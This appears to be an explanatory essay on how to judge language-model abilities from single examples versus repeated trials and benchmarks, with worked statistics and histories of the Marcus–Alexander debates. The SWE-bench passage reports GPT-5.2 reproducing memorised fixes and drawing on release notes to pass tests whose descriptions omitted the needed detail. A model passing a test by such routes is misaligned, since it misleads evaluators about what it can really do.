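# Evaluating language models across levels of difficulty: what one successful example shows and how to test for more

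## Models, prompts and test scores: the background

Evaluating a language model means giving it tasks and marking its answers to find out what it can do. A language model is a program that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some ordinary software around them. Since a prompt can ask for nearly anything, from a translation to a tax calculation, people want to know which requests a given model will handle well. Some people try the model on a task and look at the answer. Others run it on a set of tasks and count the right answers.

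A single try takes a minute and can be very persuasive, but it is harder to judge how much one can infer from it about the model's next thousand answers. That requires understanding how models produce text and what a few terms mean that people tend to use loosely.

### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This draw is called sampling, and developers use it on purpose. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on randomness in language models, sampling allows varied and creative answers, while a fixed rule would always give the same answer.

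Suppose a museum charges 9 euros per adult and 4 euros per child, and someone asks a model what 3 adults and 5 children pay. The right answer is 47. For simplicity, treat the answer as a single token, and suppose the model gives 47 a probability of 90%, 48 a probability of 6% and 37 a probability of 4%. With exactly the same model and prompt, on average nine runs in ten will give the right answer and one will give a wrong answer.

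A setting called temperature changes these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the chance of 47 rises from 90% to about 99%, and at *T* = 2 it falls to about 68%. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token every time.

In practice, a model's output still shows some variation at a temperature of zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this variation to the way providers' computers process requests in batches. This guidance for testers comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers sent identical prompts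 repeatedly at temperature zero. About 24% of the runs of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced a distinct text, compared with 9% for llama3.1-8b, a small Meta model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a distinct text.

Two answers can be worded differently and still give the same total, so researchers can use multiple-choice questions to check whether the answer itself has changed. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), researchers gave small and medium-sized models the same multiple-choice tests ten times. Each model's overall share of right answers hardly changed between repetitions, yet the small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. A stronger model did better on a different task in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature,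 write test cases for 43 requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, and it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run for 33 of the requirements, but not for the other ten. A model's overall score can therefore stay steady while its individual answers change, so one answer is only one sample of what the model might produce.

### Items, benchmarks and task domains

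An item is one question or task in a test, together with a rule for marking the answer. Each attempt at an item is a trial. An item's success rate is the fraction of its trials that succeed, and a test's success rate is the average of its items' success rates.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items that people use to score and compare models. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls such a set an "evaluation".) Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a community of researchers has adopted the set as its shared basis for comparison. One of the best known is MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional exams (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*). A program compares each chosen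 option with the answer key, and the score is the percentage right.

Most people care less about those 16,000 questions than about the task domain, which is the full range of tasks that a claim about a model covers and from which the test questions should be drawn. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different selection of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without enough evidence to show that they differ across the task domain.

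### One task, written three ways

The wording of a prompt is part of the conditions of a test. A zero-shot prompt gives the task alone, with no worked examples:

> A museum charges 9 euros per adult and 4 euros per child. How much do 3 adults and 5 children pay?

A few-shot prompt puts a small number of worked examples before the task:

> A museum charges 9 euros per adult and 4 euros per child. 2 adults and 1 child pay 22 euros. 1 adult and 4 children pay 25 euros. 3 adults and 5 children pay

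The model now only has to finish the last sentence, and the examples have shown it what sort of ending fits. The examples do not retrain the model, and they affect only its response to that prompt. MMLU has five questions per subject set aside as examples of this kind.

A chain of thought is a series of written intermediate steps that a model produces before its answer. A user can ask for one by adding "think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt, and the model might then write:

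> 3 adults pay 27 euros. 5 children pay 20 euros. 27 and 20 make 47. The answer is 47 euros.

Each step becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next token, so when it has to add 27 and 20, both numbers are already there. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this to a student who fails at a sum in the head but solves it at once with pen and paper. A few-shot prompt can also call for a chain of thought if its examples show their working. Developers have also trained some models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to reason at length in this way before answering. The choice among these forms can change a score a good deal, so a report of a success should state which one the tester used.

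### Three meanings of "can do it"

Someone who says a model can do a task may mean that it has succeeded once, that it gets the same item right nearly every time, or that it succeeds across a whole task domain, including items nobody has tried yet.

A little notation keeps these apart. Write *p*(*i*) for the probability that the model gets item *i* right in one trial under fixed conditions. (This is what Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the model's performance on an instance of a task: the average result over many attempts.) A single success shows that *p*(*i*) is above zero for one item. Reliable success on that item means that *p*(*i*) is close to 1. Success across the domain means that the average

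$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i\, p(i)$$

is high, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the domain's work that item *i* makes up. A model could total the museum tickets correctly a thousand times running and still go wrong as soon as the museum introduces a family discount. In that case *p*(*i*) is near 1 for the item that the tester repeated, and the repetitions have revealed nothing about the discount.

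A model's average score also doesn't show how reliable it is on any one item. NIST reports an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, results for the same question varied more from one attempt to the next. A user needs to know which pattern holds to decide whether to ask again or avoid certain questions altogether.

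Burden imagines a chess system that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. We can't usefully say whether such a system is good at chess without knowing which opponents it will face.

### Performance and underlying ability

Tests measure a model's performance, which psychologists and linguists distinguish from competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, while one who knows the material may still fail because of nerves.

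Both cases occur with language models, sometimes in a single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies automated tests it has not seen. In February 2026 OpenAI, which published the benchmark, stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A model that fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail, so its score would understate what it can do.

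The same benchmark also overstated models' ability. The problems and their solutions are public, so some of them were in the models' training data. Given a short snippet of one problem description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact correction that a human programmer had written. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the model's chain of thought used the software's release notes to supply a detail that the tests required but the description omitted. This is fairly close to a student cheating, though it could have happened without anyone intending it.

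Nobody can inspect an ability directly, so a working definition has to stay close to what testers can observe. A model's capability is how often it succeeds, or can be brought to succeed, on a stated task domain under stated conditions. The definition includes "can be brought to succeed" because a model that fails under one prompt, like a nervous student in an exam, might have succeeded with a different prompt or with space to write out its working.

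### Demonstrations and benchmarks

Demonstrations are the older way of presenting AI. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a machine in New York that translated Russian into English. Hutchins (2004) recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the machine used 250 words and six rules of grammar, and that the demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. For example, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) reported the 250-word vocabulary and immediately added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

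Language research relied on demonstrations for a long time afterwards. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers. The older ones remembered "toy" systems that colleagues judged by impression. One of them recalled that the measure of success was "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, wrote of a typical speech recognition project that "the work has been an experience, not an experiment". *Computational Linguistics and Human Language Technology* (2022), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, quotes this complaint and describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed it from 1985. Organisers published the task and the scoring program in advance, all teams worked with the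 same data, and a neutral agency scored their systems on test data that it had held back. Some researchers disliked being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour.

Today's benchmarks descend from that arrangement, and developers now routinely report scores on them when they release a model. People can conclude too much from a score, just as they can from a demonstration. Raji and colleagues argue that DARPA's scheme suited narrow, practical tasks such as transcribing speech. They object that researchers have since treated particular sets of questions as measures of "language understanding" in general, which no finite set can represent.

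### An invented example: the invoice chatbot

In this invented example, a small firm is considering using a chatbot in its accounts office. An employee pastes in an invoice with five lines: four boxes of paper at 6.50 euros, two toner cartridges at 48.00, ten folders at 1.20, one lamp at 31.00 and three packs of pens at 5.25. The prompt asks for the total and contains no worked examples. The chatbot correctly answers 180.75 euros.

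A colleague sees the chatbot succeed in one trial on one item, with a zero-shot prompt, and concludes that it can do the firm's invoicing arithmetic. This conclusion covers every invoice the firm sends, including those with forty lines, an early-payment discount, two tax rates or a credit carried over from last month.

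## How much one correct answer shows

The colleague in the accounts office has seen one trial and one success. That is evidence, and a short calculation gives its weight.

### One success in one try

One correct answer is evidence of how often the chatbot would get this same invoice right if the employee pasted it in repeatedly. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the rate can only be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and that each has a probability of 20% before the trial. A chatbot with a rate of 90% gives a right answer nine times as often as one with a rate of 10%, so after a right answer the 90% option should be nine times as probable as the 10% option. Multiplying each starting probability by its rate, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%. The expected rate therefore rises from 50% to 66%.

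The full version treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the trials, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend this method for small tests of language models. After *S* successes in *N* trials, the success rate has a Beta(1+*S*, 1+*N*−*S*) distribution, and its expected value is (*S*+1)/(*N*+2). For one success in one trial, that is 2/3, or 67%.

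The range around this estimate is very wide. After *N* successes in *N* trials, the probability that the true rate lies below *p* is *p*<sup>*N*+1</sup>, which is *p*² after one trial. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 16% (where *p*² = 0.025) to 99% (where *p*² = 0.975). There is a one in four chance that the chatbot gets this invoice wrong more often than right. After ten successes in ten trials, the exponent is 11, the interval narrows to between 72% and almost 100%, and the expected rate is 92%.

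The usual textbook formula for a margin of error fails here because it multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate. If every answer is correct, the margin is zero, whether the model gave one answer or ten. Bowyer and colleagues show that such intervals are unreliable in small tests generally, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also favours the uniform prior for small samples.

However, the uniform prior outweighs the result of a single trial, because in the formula (*S*+1)/(*N*+2) it acts like two imaginary trials, one right and one wrong. Other priors can also outweigh one result. A sceptic might expect a rate of 10% and an optimist 90%, each as firmly as if the opinion rested on ten earlier trials. One success would move the sceptic to 18% and the optimist to 91%, leaving them almost as far apart as before.

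### Why an easy task tells little

Often the question is which of two kinds of model someone is dealing with. A simple formula for the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty by more. Testers can estimate both numbers from right and wrong answers using item response theory. For example, suppose a weak model with ability 0 and a strong model with ability 3 each answer an easy item of difficulty −3 and a hard item of difficulty 2.

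| Result | Weak model | Strong model | Which model the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item right | 95.3% | 99.8% | Strong, by 1.05 to 1 |
| Easy item wrong | 4.7% | 0.25% | Weak, by 19 to 1 |
| Hard item right | 11.9% | 73.1% | Strong, by 6.1 to 1 |
| Hard item wrong | 88.1% | 26.9% | Weak, by 3.3 to 1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result from one model divided by its probability from the other. Someone who starts with even odds between the two models and sees a success on the easy item should be 51% confident that the model is the strong one. A success on the hard item would instead raise that confidence to 86%. About 39 independent successes on easy items would provide as much evidence as that one success on the hard item.

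Failure on the easy item would be the most informative result in the table only if ability were a single scale, with the stronger of two models ahead on every item. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They had models add pairs of long numbers without a calculator or other tools, and also replace every letter in a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on sums fell to half at about 244 digits, and Grok 4's at 73. On the letter task, Grok 4's success rate fell to half at 55 letters, and Claude 4 Sonnet's at only 16. A tester who saw Claude fail on a string of 20 letters and concluded that it was the weaker model would have been wrong about the sums.

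### The best of twenty tries

All of this assumes that the colleague ran only one trial. People who share a striking answer have often tried several times. In 2020 a forum user tested whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, could work out how many cookies are on four plates with two on each. It usually answered four. The user tried 20 times before getting "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8."

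If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a user who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one success to post. A success in a single trial favours a model with a 90% success rate over this one by 9 to 1, but a report of at least one success in 20 tries favours it by only 1.14 to 1. The posted answer is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell how much it shows unless they know how many attempts there were.

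The GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* describes a case in which rerunning the prompt undid an apparent success. The project, which analyses world news, gave a model a still from a Russian broadcast about the sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines. The model connected the picture with "Bolshaya igra", the Great Game, and explained it as part of Russia's long struggle with the West. A researcher called this a textbook example of the "glimmers" of general intelligence that others were reporting. On the second run, the model said "Bolshaya igra" was an organisation with a website. On the third, it correctly identified "Bolshaya igra" as the Channel One talk show that the picture came from.

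The GDELT Project recommends running a task three to five times in fresh sessions and crediting the model with the ability only if most runs succeed. The rule is crude, but it excludes many lucky successes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would get at least three out of five right less than 1% of the time.

People also share failures selectively. One participant in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that critics were even keener to share bad samples than enthusiasts were to share good ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has the same 88% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 20 tries.

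### Presence and absence

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3 in 2020, argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model has the knowledge, in this sense, if some combination of prompt and settings brings it out, so one example is enough to prove that it does. Proving that it doesn't would require trying every possible prompt, which nobody can do.

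The failures of 2020 support Branwen's point fairly well. Another forum user presented the cookie problem as "Exercise 11" in a textbook, and GPT-3 gave the answer "eight". GPT-3 had also done no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A reader commenting on nostalgebraist's *gpt 3 a disappointing paper* pointed out that someone had since closed half the gap to specially trained models just by rewriting the prompt. Sampling settings can also hide an ability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to the right answer and 45% to one particular wrong answer. At a temperature of zero it gives the wrong answer every time, but at a temperature of 1 it would be right in about two runs out of five.

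The other half of the remark, that a success proves a model has an ability, needs qualifying. A success is strong evidence of an ability only if a model without it would be very unlikely to succeed, and there are several reasons such a model might succeed anyway.

Luck is the easiest to calculate. On a question with four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so a right answer is at most four times as likely from a model that knows the answer as from one that guesses. In the invented invoice example, there are 100,000 possible amounts below 1,000 euros, counted to the cent, so a blind guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being 180.75.

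Recall is harder to rule out, because the training data may have included the item or a close copy, a problem known as contamination. A model that answers from recall may know only that one answer.

A prompt can also reveal the answer. If the employee's invoice had its total printed at the bottom, the chatbot only had to copy it. Users similarly reveal the answer when they ask "are you sure?" after each wrong answer and stop at the first right one.

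Even a genuine success does not show how much ability a model has. A model that is right one time in ten has some knowledge in Branwen's sense. That success rate may be enough for a programmer who can check each answer automatically and discard the wrong ones, but it is useless to an accounts office that would have to redo every sum to find the right ones.

Branwen's point also changes how to read the table of likelihood ratios. In the table, failure on an easy item favoured the weak model by 19 to 1, because the strong model almost never failed. If 5% of prompts have a flaw that defeats any model, such as a confusing layout, the weak model fails the easy item 9.5% of the time and the strong one 5.2%, so the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1. The ratio for a success stays at 1.05 to 1, because the flaw lowers both models' success rates by the same proportion. Failures are therefore evidence that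 a model lacks an ability, but much of the strength of that evidence depends on how confident the tester is in the prompt. A second failure with a quite different prompt adds far more evidence than a second failure with the same prompt.

### What GPT-3's sums showed

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on addition, giving it 2,000 random problems for each length of number, with 50 worked examples in the prompt. It got every two-digit sum right, but its success rate fell quickly as the numbers grew longer. Readers disagreed about what the correct answers showed. Some forum readers concluded that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic, and one called the results among the most revolutionary of the decade. Others suspected that it had memorized the answers to short sums.

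OpenAI had already checked whether the model could have memorised the answers. It searched the training data for its 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. It also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was trying to calculate. Readers found gaps in both arguments. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, and ordinary text contains many others, such as a diet plan that adds up calories. A model that had memorised only the sums of single digits and applied them column by column would also fail to carry the 1.

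This last method needs a table of 100 entries and never carries, so it gets a sum right unless a column other than the leftmost adds up to 10 or more. Two random digits have a 55% chance of adding up to less than 10, so the method's success rate is 0.55 for two-digit numbers, 0.55² for three-digit numbers, and so on.

| Digits in each number | Different sums possible | GPT-3's success rate | Adding without ever carrying |
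|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 100% | 55% |
| 3 | 810,000 | about 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 81 million | about 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | about 9% | 9% |

GPT-3 did far better on short sums than a method that never carries. For two-digit sums, a memorized table of all the answers could easily explain this. Such a table is less plausible for three-digit sums, since few of the test sums turned up in the training data, so GPT-3 was probably doing some calculation. It could not have memorized a complete table for five-digit sums, but its success rate there was no higher than that of the method without carrying. A correct five-digit sum is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 could carry, unless the sum involved a carry. Anyone with the 2,000 answers could have checked whether it could carry by sorting them into sums with and without carries.

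(The column-by-column method is only a yardstick. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* points out that GPT-3's software did not split numbers into single digits, so whatever procedure it had learned probably did not work digit by digit.)

Testing longer numbers distinguishes much better between the explanations, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible sums by 100 while the rule for carrying stays the same. Hou and colleagues tested four later models on addition without tools. The length at which a model still got half its sums right ranged from 73 digits for Grok 4 to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 73 digits, a method that never carries would succeed less than once in a billion billion sums. These models must therefore be carrying, though this does not show what GPT-3 was doing in 2020.

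In the same debate, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether GPT-3, if it really did its sums, had learned ordinary arithmetic from text or had a general ability to learn any formal system from examples. The second would be remarkable. Evaluators can tell the two apart by testing the model on "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else. A model with the general ability should do about as well on a simple fake system as on real arithmetic.

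Later evidence mostly points to the narrower ability. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments in which models that were good at standard addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Some also gave different answers to A+B and B+A. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All three were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, even though binary has fewer digit sums to learn. A long correct sum is therefore good evidence that a model can add decimal numbers, but much weaker evidence that it understands addition in any notation.

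### From one invoice to the next

The colleague's conclusion about the firm's invoicing combines inferences, some much stronger than others. The first is about how often the model would answer the same prompt correctly, and the interval from 16% to 99% applies only to that.

Repeating the prompt would narrow the interval but, as with the museum tickets, would not show how well the model handles other invoices. That requires testing it on different invoices, drawn at random from those the firm sends. Ten successes on ten such invoices give the same interval of 72% to 100%, but it now applies to the firm's invoices in general. An invoice that an employee happened to have at hand is a poor substitute for a random draw because it may be shorter and tidier than most.

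Success rates can fall faster on harder tasks than the extra chances for error would suggest. Hou and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and task, and the assumption that errors are independent failed on every one. Success rates stayed near 100% for short inputs and then fell faster than independent errors would allow. Suppose a chatbot gets 99% of five-line invoices right. If each line carried its own small, independent risk of error, the success rate on forty-line invoices, which are eight times as long, would be 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or 92%. That estimate looks optimistic given these results, although the tasks were sums, letter strings and products of symbols from quantum physics, so the findings may not carry over exactly to invoices.

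A model may even change its method as a task grows. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. When they made it follow one prescribed procedure, its success rate fell along a smooth curve like the other models'. They suspect that it otherwise uses different procedures at different lengths. If so, its success on short sums may be evidence about a procedure it doesn't use on long ones. Adding an early-payment discount or a second tax rate to the colleague's five-line invoice is a bigger change than adding lines, because it requires a new operation.

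## Single examples in public debate about AI

The accounts office can check its colleague's conclusion by trying more invoices. People who argue about AI in public also infer a general ability from one answer, but their readers seldom see the model's other answers. A few of these arguments are documented well enough to trace from the first example to the outcome.

### Grape juice, a table and a bathing suit

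In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of failures by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Given a prompt about two trophies and then one more, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that learning from text alone had produced superficial knowledge and that it was time to invest in different approaches.

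That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described six of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." It also suggested sawing a door in half to get a wide table through the doorway, and had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis inferred that GPT-3 learns which words go together but nothing about what they refer to.

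Marcus and Davis expected readers to object that a better prompt would have worked. GPT-3 did correctly call the grape juice safe when they presented it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is compatible with Branwen's view that a model can know something without being reliable.

Marcus and Davis also published all the tests behind the article, which few people on either side of these arguments do. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 runs, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and left the ones it handled well out of the count.

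The full list also shows how much the results depended on the settings. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half at zero, but taking the table apart at 0.7. In another of the six published failures, GPT-3 continued a story about lemonade stirred with a cigarette by bringing up the Cremation Association of North America. It did this at 0.7, but its continuation at zero was fine. The article showed only the failures. The grape juice example was more robust, because GPT-3 got it wrong in all four runs, though two of them had a word missing from the prompt by mistake.

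### The same prompts two years later

In June 2022 Scott Alexander gave the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He gave it 4.5 on the six prompts from the 2020 article. He blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 both continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus had counted as wrong. Alexander pointed out that Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he asked outright for the person's most likely first language, the new model answered English.

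Alexander concluded that the next model or two would correct each published flaw, so a list of flaws is weak evidence about the limits of this kind of AI. He added that Marcus could still be right about those limits.

Any such rerun could mislead if the developer has fixed the famous examples individually. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation that GPT-3 had once answered with rambling nonsense and later answered with the same sensible reply every time. Alexander had tried a similar prompt alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign of such fixes.

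A more serious flaw in his method was that he had rerun only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Suppose GPT-3 had not changed and got each of these prompts right half the time. It would then get about half of its old failures right on a second run, and it would get at least four out of six right 34% of the time.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, 80 examples at a single setting. The share of successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. The answers were less bizarre than in 2020, but some had got worse. For example, GPT-3 had correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus called the overall improvement slight. The samples are too small to establish even a slight improvement, because the five-point difference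 has a margin of error of roughly 13 points in each direction.

The two sides then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that any given example had become more likely to succeed, but argued that the general kind of failure mattered more than the particular strings he had tested. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, because he expected the same. He objected to inferring a permanent limit from current failures. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked a faculty adults have.

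*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. This fits Alexander's forecast about known examples but has no bearing on Marcus's offer, which was about examples he had yet to invent.

### A bet on five pictures

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerned models that draw pictures from descriptions. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts correctly into a whole. When asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix the problem. Vitor, a commenter, thought the errors occurred because the model lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building a general intelligence.

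They bet 100 dollars on what the best image model would do on 1 June 2025. The five prompts asked for:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a child on a llama in a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
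- a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral, in pixel art

The model had ten tries at each prompt. It passed a prompt if at least one picture was right in every detail, and Alexander would win the bet if it passed three.

Scott Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, and he thought it had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two prompts and got a third right on the eleventh picture, but the bet allowed only ten.

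Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Only the image of the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
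| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, later 1 of 5 | Alexander, then outside raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Outside raters |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 of 5 | Outside raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

Branwen, whom the two had named as referee, agreed in June 2025 that Alexander had won. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts the bet in full and presents the result as evidence that "real understanding" is only matching deeper patterns.

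The terms were generous to the model. Soon after agreeing to them, Vitor wrote in a 2022 comment on Marcus's blog that counting only the best picture made the task too easy. A model that draws each picture correctly one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of at least one good picture in ten tries, and so a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning. Even a model that succeeds one time in ten would win 77% of the time.

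That calculation assumes the same success rate on every prompt, but real models' success rates vary between prompts. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) gives the number of good pictures out of ten for each prompt. DALL-E 3 had nine for the cat, two for the farmer and none for the other three. It drew 22% of the pictures correctly but still lost, because nearly all of its successes were on one prompt.

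Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try, a far stronger result than the bet required. A model with a success rate of one in five per picture would do this about once in 3,000 attempts at the full set, and a model needs a rate of about 87% to have an even chance of it. The number of tries is therefore better evidence than the win itself of how good the model had become at these five prompts.

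In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data, or a developer might have trained a model on similar pictures. Marcus also gave new counterexamples. GPT-4o failed four consecutive times when he asked it for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

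Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that his post had already admitted this. The post ended with a harder prompt that GPT-4o did not get quite right, combining a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper with a set headline. On contamination, he said that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. An Astral Codex Ten reader who tried altered versions of Marcus's older prompts found that GPT-4o succeeded with coloured blocks and with a horse riding a cowboy. But the image for the reader's version of one of Marcus's newer prompts, with a left-handed writer and a watch showing 3:20, was full of errors.

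Alexander has the stronger argument about contamination, since memorised pictures would not help with new combinations. But "mastery" was too strong a word for a model that failed on his own harder prompt. Neither man systematically varied the number of objects and relations. If a model's success rate falls as pictures get more complicated, someone who wants a particular result can make it more likely by asking for a simpler or more complicated picture.

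Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised. Vitor had never expected the bet to settle the question scientifically. It was useful because it made two people state their intuitions in a form that could turn out wrong, and made it harder to change the criteria afterwards.

### Release days and 722 manuscripts

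People now post demonstrations of a new model within hours of its release. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) reports that the same five filled his social media feed after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. People had the model recreate Minecraft from a single prompt, paint itself in MS Paint, write code that draws a game controller or a pelican on a bicycle, and simulate a ball bouncing in a rotating box.

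A working game is much better evidence than a correct sum because its code has many parts that must fit together, which makes luck a very unlikely explanation. The model could still be relying on recall, since programmers have published many imitations of Minecraft and a developer would be likely to train a model on a stock demonstration before release. Viewers also see only the part of the game that the poster chose to play. Reusing the same task makes it easy to compare a new model with last year's, but a game with newly invented rules would be better evidence of a general ability to write games.

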